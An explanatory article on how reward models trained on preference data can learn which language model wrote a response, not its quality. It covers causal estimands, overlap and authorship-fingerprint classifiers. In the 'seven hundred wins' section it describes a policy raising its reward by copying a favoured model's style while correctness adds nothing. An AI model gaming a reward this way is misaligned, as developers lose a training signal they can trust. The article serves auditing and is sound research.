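# Confounding by response source in preference data: testing whether a reward model learns quality or authorship

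## Preference data, reward models and the models that write the responses

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a judge found better. Developers of language models use these records to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The responses in the preference data usually come from language models too, often from several, and each model has habits of wording and layout that a careful reader or another program can recognise. Some models also win more comparisons than others, so a reward model can predict a good share of the judges' choices by learning which models' habits go with winning. This is confounding by response source, and it can produce scores much like those of a reward model that judges quality.

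### From a prompt to a reward

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. A response's source, or generator, is the language model or person that wrote it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the two responses can come from different sources. A researcher may draw one from a base model and the other from a model the researcher controls, which makes source confounding possible.

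According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the label usually comes from a human annotator, a language model with careful instructions for judging, or both. The recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, uses an AI judge. As Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the recipe starts with 271,000 prompts and collects responses from a pool of strong models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the responses, and the top-scoring one is labeled as chosen and paired with a lower-scoring one labeled as rejected. The judging alone costs about $10,000.

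Geng and colleagues replaced the AI judge with a cheaper fixed rule that always chooses the response from the larger of two models in the same family. When they had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, its labels agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the pairs. They acknowledge that the smaller model sometimes writes the better response, in which case the rule mislabels the pair. AI judges are also imperfect, and Geng and colleagues cite an estimate of around 65% for GPT-4's agreement with human annotators.

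Developers train the reward model on the labelled pairs. It is typically a language model whose output at the last token of the response serves as the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic procedure. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the "policy", generates responses, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model therefore scores text that nobody has labelled, generated by a policy that may not have produced any of the responses in the preference data.

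Preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Amazon's recipe in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has eight stages and saves the preference reward for the last, where it shapes open-ended quality that no hard test can verify. The developers put it last because they consider it the reward most exposed to gaming and want the policy to spend as little time as possible training on it.

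Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) treats this as training an implicit reward model, so DPO can also pick up a shortcut in the pairs.

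Lambert also remarks that preference training is largely about the style of language and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. This complicates any audit, because some of what distinguishes one source from another may be what people want. An auditor who removes every trace of style will also remove some quality.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers response a to response b is then

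P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the sum of

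loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences. The loss does not depend on why a response won. The reward model can lower it by using any feature of the text that helps distinguish chosen from rejected responses, whether that feature is a correct proof or frequent bullet points.

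The preference probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt, since it cancels within every pair. A score of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and it does not show that a response is better than a response to another prompt that scored 2.4. The data can identify the gap in score between two responses to the same prompt, under causal assumptions that the next section discusses.

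Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the reward to an Elo rating in chess, which measures a player against a field of opponents. They show that the best-fitting reward also depends on the policy that generated the training responses. The fitted scores can therefore change when a different policy writes the responses, even if the judges and prompts stay the same.

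### What a confounder is

Suppose a town's bakery sells excellent bread in brown paper, and its supermarket sells mediocre bread in plastic. The wrapping helps shoppers choose a better loaf, but it doesn't affect the taste. Where the bread comes from determines both its wrapping and its quality. A factor like this is called a confounder: it influences two things and so creates an association between them, even though neither causes the other. Wrapping a supermarket loaf in brown paper would reveal the confounding, because the bread would taste no better.

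In preference data, the source of a response is a confounder. The model that wrote a response determines much of its style and quality, so style correlates with winning even when judges don't care about that style. The person who asks and judges can also be a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also happen to like jargon. We treat the source separately because dataset designers choose which models write the responses, and their choices have varied widely.

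### Three ways to build a dataset

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a log of 1,799,991 such votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Researchers can use this log to measure how often each model wins, but they can't examine the responses because it contains no text. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) describes two smaller releases that include the responses, one with 106,134 votes from the summer of 2024 and one with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models from 2025.

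Blind voting prevents a model's reputation from influencing votes, but voters, and later the reward model, can still respond to its style. Pairing models of similar performance limits this problem somewhat, because the source of a response is then less predictive of which response wins. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's original paper, the organisers concentrated votes on such pairs to rank models with fewer votes, so the benefit for reward model training is incidental.

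A designer can instead take all the responses in a comparison from one source. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for Community Alignment, the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. At each turn of a conversation, the annotator picks a favourite among four responses from the same Llama model. Because the same model wrote the chosen and rejected responses, authorship cannot explain the label.

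Zhang and colleagues found that responses drawn from a single model tend to be versions of the same answer. They tested 21 models on everyday prompts, drawing four responses at a time. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked a model to write four responses together and make them represent diverse values. Community Alignment uses this method, except that in the first turn only three of the responses come from the diversity prompt and the fourth is the model's default answer. This difference in instructions may leave a recognisable trace in the responses, even though they all come from the same source. A dataset with only one source also provides no evidence of how a reward model will treat text from other sources.

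PRISM, an earlier public dataset, contains both arrangements. Verhoeven and colleagues report that its conversations open with responses from a pool of 21 models, and that each later turn offers two responses from a single model. PRISM is therefore useful for comparing the two arrangements within one group of annotators.

In the most extreme kind of preference dataset, the stronger model's response is always the chosen one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, describes such a dataset, called Dolci Think DPO. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers paired a response from Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, and marked the first chosen and the second rejected. They did this partly because training their model to imitate the larger Qwen's responses had made it worse, while it could still learn from the contrast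 between good and bad responses. Few openly available models showed their reasoning, which also made it hard to collect responses from a large pool of models.

Here source and label are the same variable. Any difference between the two Qwen models, whether in the soundness of their reasoning or their use of headings, also separates chosen from rejected responses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that style then predicts the label regardless of quality. Labelling by model size also does not always pick the better response. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with known correct answers for other pairs of models. On reasoning tasks, when exactly one of the two responses was correct, the label favoured it only about two-thirds of the time.

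### Seven hundred wins in a thousand

An invented case shows how far pure recognition can go. A dataset holds 1,000 pairs, each with one response by model A and one by model B, and judges preferred A's response in 700 of them. Take a scorer that cannot tell a good answer from a bad one but can tell A from B. It gives all of A's responses one score and all of B's another, and training has only the gap d between the two scores to adjust. The total loss is

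−700 log σ(d) − 300 log σ(−d),

and it is smallest where σ(d) = 0.7, that is, at d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The average loss per pair falls to 0.61, from 0.69 for a scorer that treats every pair as a coin toss. The scorer is right 70% of the time. It is also perfectly calibrated: it predicts a 70% chance for A, and A wins 70% of the time. On fresh pairs from the same two models it will do equally well, as long as A's win rate holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream behaviour. This scorer gives no cause for alarm on the first two.

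A may have deserved all 700 of its wins, in which case authorship is real evidence of which response is better. But a scorer that relies on authorship makes different errors from one that judges quality, even if both are right 70% of the time overall. A scorer that judges quality, and is equally accurate whichever model wrote the better response, would get 490 of A's 700 wins and 210 of B's 300 right. A scorer that recognises A's responses and always prefers them gets all 700 of A's wins right and none of B's.

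The scorer therefore cannot detect when A writes a bad answer. If A invents a citation where B gives the correct one, A's response still scores 0.85 higher. If A writes both responses, one right and one wrong, they receive the same score.

If a third model, C, imitates A's style well, its responses get A's score, because the scorer identifies A only from the text. The scorer then gives C a 70% chance of beating B, although no judge has compared the two and every answer from C may be wrong. In reinforcement learning, the policy is in C's position. It can gain 0.85 points by writing like A, and being right adds nothing to its score. Once all its responses read like A's, they get the same score, and training has no signal left.

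Real reward models presumably fall between this caricature and a model that scores only quality. Suppose a model adds a bonus of 0.5 for A's style to an otherwise fair quality score. If B's response is better by 0.3, A's still scores 0.2 higher, and the model gives A a 55% chance of winning. If B's is better by a full point, B still wins. The bonus therefore causes wrong rankings in close comparisons, and overall accuracy does not show how large it is.

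## Stating the causal question and its assumptions

The bonus of 0.5 for A's style is a causal effect, the amount a response's score would rise if someone rewrote it in A's style without changing its content. An auditor cannot read this number directly from a preference dataset, because A's style always occurs there with A's knowledge and mistakes. To estimate it, the auditor needs to state explicitly what causes what.

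### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In a preference dataset, the source of a response has an arrow to its quality, because some models know more and reason better than others. "Quality" here means whatever makes the response a better answer to the prompt, such as being correct and complete. The source also has an arrow to style, meaning wording and layout that could change without changing the content. Quality affects the label, and style may too, since some judges like headings or a friendly tone. The prompt affects quality, style and the label. A hard question lowers quality, a request for a recipe leads to numbered lists, and judges look for different things in a proof and a poem.

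Some datasets also have a direct arrow from source to label. In Dolci Think DPO, the larger Qwen model's response is always the chosen one, so the text of the two responses doesn't affect the label. An AI judge related to one of the sources may favour that source, which has much the same effect as a direct arrow even if the judge is reacting to something in the text.

Response length has different roles in published causal graphs because researchers have asked different questions. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew an early graph of reward modelling to study how content affects the reward. They treated length as a confounder because it varies with content. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied how the choice of model affects a judge's preference. They treated length as a mediator, a step on the path from a cause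 to its effect, because a model can win by writing longer answers.

### What blind labelling does and does not fix

If the judges do not know who wrote each response, the source can influence the label only through the text. If models C and D produced exactly the same two responses as A and B, the judges would have no reason to treat the pairs differently. So the source does not confound the effect of the whole text on the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that the assumption of no confounding is "about who scores the texts and not their contents".

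The effect of style alone is another matter. The source confounds it, much as the choice of shop confounded the link between wrapping and taste, through this path in the graph:

style ← source → quality → label.

Comparing only responses from the same source closes the confounding path through source. Style and quality can still be correlated within one source's output, for instance if a model writes longer responses on subjects it knows well.

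Developers can blind AI judges too. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) describes a training method in which one model, the Critic, compares a newly generated response with the earlier one it was meant to improve. The trainer shuffles the two responses and does not tell the Critic which is new. This removes the direct arrow from source to label but leaves the paths through the text.

A reward model's input never includes the source of a response, so source can affect the reward only through the text. The auditor's task is to find out which parts of the text carry that effect.

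### Three effects to estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate. The question "Does the reward model favour A?" could refer to at least three different estimands.

One is the effect of style on reward with content fixed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define it for any attribute that a response either has or lacks. Let y₁ be a version of the response with the attribute and y₀ a version that is otherwise identical. Then

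style effect = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀).

The difference in average reward between responses with and without an attribute can misrepresent the attribute's effect, as Reber and colleagues explain. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, the comparison will show an effect of sentiment even when the reward model's scores depend only on typos.

The average also depends on which responses it covers. Removing A's style from A's responses may change the reward by a different amount than adding it to B's. Reber and colleagues advise choosing the average that fits the question. The effect of adding the style to responses that lack it is probably more relevant to an auditor worried about reinforcement learning, because a policy would make that change.

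Another estimand is the effect of source on reward with measured quality fixed. Suppose an expert or a set of tests gives each response a quality score m. The auditor compares A's and B's responses to the same prompts at each level of m, and averages:

source effect = average over m of (mean reward of A's responses at m − mean reward of B's responses at m).

This includes the effect of style, along with every aspect of quality that m misses.

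The remaining estimand is the gap between the reward model's source effect and people's. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, estimate a version of it without holding quality fixed. They take people's preferences from Chatbot Arena, whose Elo ratings imply an expected win rate for model O against a reference model R:

P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)).

A reward model then scores responses from both models. The logistic function converts each difference in score to a probability, and the average of these probabilities is the reward model's own win rate for O. The measure of bias, the Mismatch Degree, is the absolute difference between this win rate and the one implied by Elo, P(O), divided by the larger of P(O) and 1 − P(O). If O leads by 50 Elo points, people should prefer it 57% of the time. A reward model that gives it 80% has a gap of 23 percentage points and a Mismatch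 Degree of 0.40. The absolute value hides the direction of the gap, so an auditor should also report the signed gap.

The two win rates in this calculation come from different prompts. Arena visitors write their own, while Zhu and colleagues scored responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark. They justify this by citing a 98% rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena. Two benchmarks can rank models in nearly the same order and still give different win rates for the same pair, so some of the gap may come from the prompts.

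### Which of them is bias

A style effect is not a bias if people share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed people and preference models the same pairs of responses, edited to differ mainly in one feature. The models preferred responses with lists 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. On vague responses, they disagreed in more than half. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore argue that a model should favour a feature about as often as people do, which need not be 50% of the time.

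A source effect at equal measured quality is not necessarily a bias either, because a source's record is evidence about quality. Suppose an expert scores responses from 1 to 5. Source A's responses average 4 and source B's average 3, and half of the variation in scores within each source is noise. If a response from each source scores 3.5, the expert probably scored A's a little too low and B's a little too high. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the best estimates of true quality are 3.75 for A's response and 3.25 for B's. A reward model that prefers A's response may therefore be responding to a difference in quality that the expert missed.

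The gap between the reward model and people best fits the name "bias", but only if the comparison holds quality fixed. The overall gap can be zero even when a scorer relies entirely on authorship. The scorer in the earlier example uses only authorship and gives A a 70% chance of being preferred in every pair. People also prefer A in 70% of pairs, so the overall gap is zero. Suppose A's response is better in 550 of the 1,000 pairs, B's is better in 150, and the two are equally good in 300. Suppose also that people choose the better response when there is one and otherwise split evenly.

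| Pairs | Number | People choose A | Scorer's probability for A | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's response is better | 550 | 100% | 70% | −30 |
| Equally good | 300 | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| B's response is better | 150 | 0% | 70% | +70 |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The 20 points in the row of equally good responses are the favouritism an auditor is looking for.

Bias is defined only relative to a standard that the auditor has named, and human preference may be a poor one. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and note that its voters may focus more on surface features than on facts. If voters favor A's style too much and the reward model copies that preference exactly, the gap is zero, but the reward model is still wrong about which answers are true. A developer who cares about accuracy should measure the gap against expert judgments or checked answers.

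The style effect is worth measuring even where it matches people's taste, because the developer can use it to see how much a policy can gain by copying the style. People may like lists a little and still not want one in every answer.

### Potential outcomes for preference data

Preference data can reveal effects on the label only under certain assumptions, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out using potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what would happen under a given treatment, whether or not anyone applies it. In their account, the treatment is everything the judge reads, namely a prompt x and two responses y and y′. The potential outcome L(x; y, y′) is 1 if the judge would prefer y and 0 if they would prefer y′. Each judge has a potential outcome for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but the dataset records only the outcomes for those the judge saw.

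They make three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the judge's potential outcome for the pair in the record. This would fail if, say, the website had cut off the end of a long response that the dataset stores in full.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the texts that a judge sees are independent of that judge's potential outcomes. The medical experts who ask niche questions and enjoy jargon violate this.
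- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions, the share of judges who preferred y among those who saw the pair equals the share who would prefer it in the whole population. Combined with the Bradley-Terry model, this identifies the difference in reward:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = σ⁻¹(P(L = 1 | x, y, y′)),

where σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) undoes the logistic function. "Identifies" means that unlimited data of this kind would pin the number down. It does not promise that a reward model trained on a finite dataset will find it.

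Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when unconfoundedness fails, using a dataset in which some pairs are judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, each on a different type of prompt. An augmented version adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, which let them vary how often the judge's objective matched the prompt type. When the objective and prompt type were unrelated in training, a plain reward model that received the objective as an input was right on 60.0% of mismatched test pairs. When they always matched in training, its accuracy on mismatched pairs fell to 54.9%, while its accuracy on matched pairs rose from 60.9% to 64.1%. A model that was also trained to avoid encoding the prompt type did better at most levels of confounding, but its accuracy on mismatched pairs was still only 53.5% when training contained no mismatched pairs.

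Positivity is not realistic if taken literally, since almost every response in a dataset appears only once and most possible responses never appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions. Latent sufficiency says that the reward depends on the text only through a limited set of features, such as truthfulness, tone and topic. Latent positivity requires every combination of those features, across the prompt and both responses, to have some chance of appearing. Under these assumptions, the labels on observed texts identify the preference between new texts with the same features.

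Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With data from several different environments, the reward may be identifiable under weaker conditions. A dataset with many sources, each with its own mixture of style and quality, might offer some of that variety.

### How distinct sources break positivity

Suppose A always uses headings and always includes a worked example, and B never does either. Judges prefer A in 700 of 1,000 pairs. A reward function that gives 0.85 points for headings and nothing for the example fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives 0.85 for the example and nothing for headings, or one that splits the 0.85 points between them. Ten million more pairs from A and B would not show which of these functions is correct. Judgments of a response with headings and no example would help, but neither source writes such a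 response.

The choice of sources therefore limits what a reward model can learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point about rejected responses, which may come from the same policy as the chosen ones, an earlier checkpoint, an adversarial generator or people. The model learns different distinctions from each source, and the reward is underdetermined outside the range of the data.

A strong correlation between two features makes it hard to learn their relative weights, even when the correlation isn't perfect. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built a reward from two features of real responses, truthfulness (weighted one quarter) and instruction following (three quarters). They varied the correlation, across pairs of responses, between the differences in the two features. Only pairs where the features favour different responses show how to trade one off against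 the other. If the differences are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at a correlation of zero and 14% at 0.9.

As the correlation in the training data rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs of the same kind and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the features disagreed. An auditor who checked only ordinary held-out accuracy would have seen only the smaller drop. The correlation in the full dataset, UltraFeedback, was 0.63, so a substantial correlation can arise in real preference data.

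The same condition is called overlap when an analyst compares two groups while adjusting for other variables. An analyst can estimate the effect of style while adjusting for source only if each source writes in both styles, and the effect of source while adjusting for quality only if both sources produce responses at every quality level. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's length correction needs some long and some short responses from every model, and that the benchmark does not check whether it has them. The paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where they are missing.

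Overlap requires each response to have at least some probability η of coming from either source, given the variables an analyst adjusts for. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that no classifier using those variables can then identify the source with accuracy above 1 − η. An auditor can therefore use a classifier's accuracy to test overlap. If a classifier tells A from B correctly 97% of the time, η is at most 0.03, and for some responses the less likely source has a probability of 3% or lower. Weighting responses by the inverse of that probability would count a few of them 33 times or more.

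So an auditor cannot simply adjust for everything. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adjusting for more variables makes hidden confounding less plausible, but also makes the treatment more predictable and overlap less plausible. This problem is extreme with text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The topic may affect both the tone and the speed of the reply, which is a reason to adjust for the whole text. But the whole text determines whether the email is polite, so there are no polite and rude emails with the same text to compare.

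Their solution is to train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, once for each tone, and to adjust only for its two predictions. This discards wording that reveals the tone but has no other bearing on the reply. The result is a controlled direct effect, the effect of tone with the confounding parts of the text held fixed. An auditor can likewise adjust for features that bear on quality and leave out quirks that only identify the source. This approach fails if the quality-related features also reveal the source, as they would if A were always right and B always wrong.

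### Quality as a mediator, and the trouble with prompts

*Causation, mediation and explanation*, a book review in epidemiology, illustrates mediation with smoking, which raises blood pressure and so contributes to heart disease. If smokers have twice the risk of heart disease, and adjusting for blood pressure reduces that to 1.5 times, about half of the extra risk appears to come from smoking's effect on blood pressure. The adjustment separates out one way smoking does harm, but doesn't show that smoking is less dangerous than it seemed.

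Quality also lies between source and label. A may win 70% of comparisons mostly because its answers are better, and adjusting for quality removes that part of its lead. The full 70% is useful for choosing a model to deploy, while the lead that remains after adjustment is what matters to someone who suspects that a reward model recognises A. If the question is how style affects the label, quality lies on the confounding path through the source, so adjusting for it removes confounding along that path. But style can also affect quality, as when a clear layout makes an answer easier to use, and adjusting for quality then removes that part of style's effect.

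Length control on AlpacaEval shows how much this kind of adjustment can change the answer. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, tends to favour long responses. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the original and adjusted win rates with human win rates for three sets of GPT-4 responses, and the adjusted rates were further from the human ones for all three.

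| GPT-4's responses | Human win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The adjusted rate estimates what the judge would choose if the responses were equally long, while people judged them at their actual lengths. Some of the extra length presumably carried content people wanted. The two findings are compatible because one concerns the ranking of many models and the other a single model answering in different ways.

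A developer could also game the adjustment by cutting short the model's answers to questions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues weakly penalise large length coefficients to prevent this.

Prompt difficulty can bias a comparison that adjusts for quality. Suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard. Source A passes a correctness check on 90% of the easy prompts and 60% of the hard ones, and source B passes on 80% and 20%. A reward model scores every response to a hard prompt one point lower, and its scores don't depend on the source. If an auditor compares only the responses that passed, the mix of prompts will differ between sources, because 40% of A's passes are on hard prompts and only 20% of B's are. A's passing responses therefore score 0.2 points lower on average, and the reward model appears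 to be biased against A.

Source and difficulty both affect quality, so among responses of equal quality they become associated even if they are unrelated overall. Statisticians call this collider bias. *Not always towards the null*, an epidemiology paper on this kind of error, warns that the bias can go in either direction.

The penalty for hard prompts in this example is plausible because Bradley-Terry training does not fix the overall level of each prompt's scores. Comparing A and B on the same prompt removes the penalty, but A's lead may still be larger on some prompts than on others. Other unmeasured common causes of quality and reward can also remain.

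### Experiments on the reward model, observations of people

A person who has judged a pair cannot judge an edited version of it without being influenced by the first judgment. Past labels are observational, so the auditor has to take the combinations of style and quality that the sources happened to produce. A reward model is a program, so anyone with access to it can score a response, edit it and score it again. This makes both potential outcomes available. Positivity is also no longer an obstacle, because the auditor can write combinations that neither source supplied, such as a response with headings but no worked example. The remaining difficulty is that an edit meant to change one attribute may change others.

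*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to reward models for generated video. It requires each edit to be visible to people, to change only the property under test, and to produce a video that a generator might plausibly have made. One edit cuts a video into six segments and shuffles them. In a validation sample, people preferred the original every time. The best of nine reward models scored the original higher in 60.8% of pairs, and six of the nine were at or below chance. When the inferior video came from a smaller generator, the best reward model was right 89.6% of the time. Changing the generator alters the picture, the motion and the match to the prompt together, so high accuracy on such pairs does not show which of these differences the reward model responded to.

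Auditors can run experiments on people too, but they need to collect new labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues gathered three judgements on each of 100 edited pairs per feature. The preference models scored the same pairs, so the two sets of preferences are directly comparable. They also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. That figure is observational, and under the causal graph it could arise because annotators like lists or because the better models write more of them.

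An experiment on a finished reward model does not reveal where its preferences came from. A preference for source A's style might come from the preference pairs, or it might already have been present in the underlying language model before reward training. Telling these apart requires changing the association between source and label in the training data, retraining the reward model, and checking whether the preference changes too.

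## Testing whether the text reveals its source

Before testing whether a reward model favours source A, an auditor can check whether the text of a response reveals its source. The auditor trains a separate classifier to predict each response's source, which doesn't require the reward model. The regularities the classifier relies on are called the source's generator fingerprint.

The method comes from the study of human authorship, where scholars tell writers apart by their use of function words and short runs of letters. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) treated each language model as an author. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on counts of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, letters or parts of speech). On texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude, the average F1 score was 0.91, where 1 would mean that every text was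 attributed correctly. A related classifier that separated human from machine text worked about as well on new subjects, but missed much more machine text when it came from a model absent from the training data.

### How to run the test

The auditor starts with responses from known sources, ideally to the same prompts. If source A answered mostly coding questions and source B mostly recipe requests, a classifier could tell them apart by subject alone. When the sources share few prompts, a second classifier given only the prompts will show how much of the first classifier's accuracy comes from the subject.

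All responses to a given prompt go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier may recognise a test response because it saw a near-copy in training, such as another sample from the same model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) divide the prompts into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test set. They also use only the training groups to choose the vocabulary and scale the features, so that no information from the test responses leaks into training.

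The first classifier should be simple. A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word or short phrase occurs and ignores their order. TF-IDF, a common way to scale these counts, reduces the influence of words that appear in most responses. Logistic regression learns a weight for each word or phrase for each source, so the auditor can read the weights to see which ones identify a source.

The second classifier is a pretrained language model with a classification layer, fine-tuned on the same responses. It can also use word order, layout and the structure of an argument. Most reward models are fine-tuned language models too, so its accuracy is the better guide to how well a reward model could detect a response's source.

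Both scores should be compared with chance, which is 1/K for K equally frequent sources, or the most frequent source's share of the responses if the sources are unequal. Suppose the test data has 200 prompts, each with one response from A and one from B. Chance is 50%, and the standard error for 400 guesses is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. Luck could easily produce a score of 53% but would be unlikely to produce 60%. Responses to the same prompt are not fully independent, so resampling whole prompts is a safer way to estimate the error.

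### Telling five chat models apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model to prompts from UltraChat, a public set of dialogues, and held back 1,000 per model for testing. A bag-of-words classifier identified the right model 85.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A fine-tuned language model reached 97.1% using only the first 512 tokens of each response.

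Familiar prompts do not explain the result. In a parallel experiment with four smaller open models, a classifier trained on UltraChat was right 96.3% of the time on UltraChat and 92.4% on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations.

To find out which cues mattered, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier sees | Accuracy on five chat models |
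|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Chance | 20.0% |

Word choice alone accounts for most of the accuracy in identifying the source, since shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only about six points once punctuation had been removed. The distinctive words were mostly connective ones: ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", and Claude often used "according to" and "based on". The first token of a response was enough for about 50% accuracy.

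Formatting adds a partly separate signal, which instructions do not remove. When Sun and colleagues asked the four open models for plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and with a limit of 100 words it fell to 93.0%. Imposing a house style on every source therefore does not make the sources anonymous. Code can also reveal its source. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier identified which of five models had written a piece of code 95.4% of the time.

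An auditor may be able to identify a text's source without training a model. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single story, news article or op-ed and asked which model wrote it, without providing examples or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. It seldom named the exact model. This method therefore suits some datasets much better than others.

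### Closely related sources

Many preference datasets draw on several sizes or versions of one model, whose responses may still be distinguishable. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested an extreme case by training models from scratch on identical data. When three models differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, a fine-tuned classifier identified the source of a text 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. For three models of different sizes, it was right 55.6% of the time.

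These effects are small. The fingerprints left by data order and initial weights faded as training went on, and Suzuki and colleagues think these differences, mostly in word frequencies, are unlikely to matter much in practice. Six public models with different training data were far easier to tell apart, with 85.0% accuracy against a chance level of 16.7%. A dataset whose responses all come from near-identical training runs probably contains little information about authorship for a reward model to learn.

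Modarres and colleagues studied the range between these extremes, using 19 instruction-tuned models and 799 open-ended prompts. Their main classifier was a logistic regression that combined word counts, layout, grammar and an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning). It picked the correct model family out of eight 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. When it had to tell apart two models from the same family, where chance is 50%, its accuracy was 61.4% for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, 79.4% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and 94.4% for two releases of Mistral Small.

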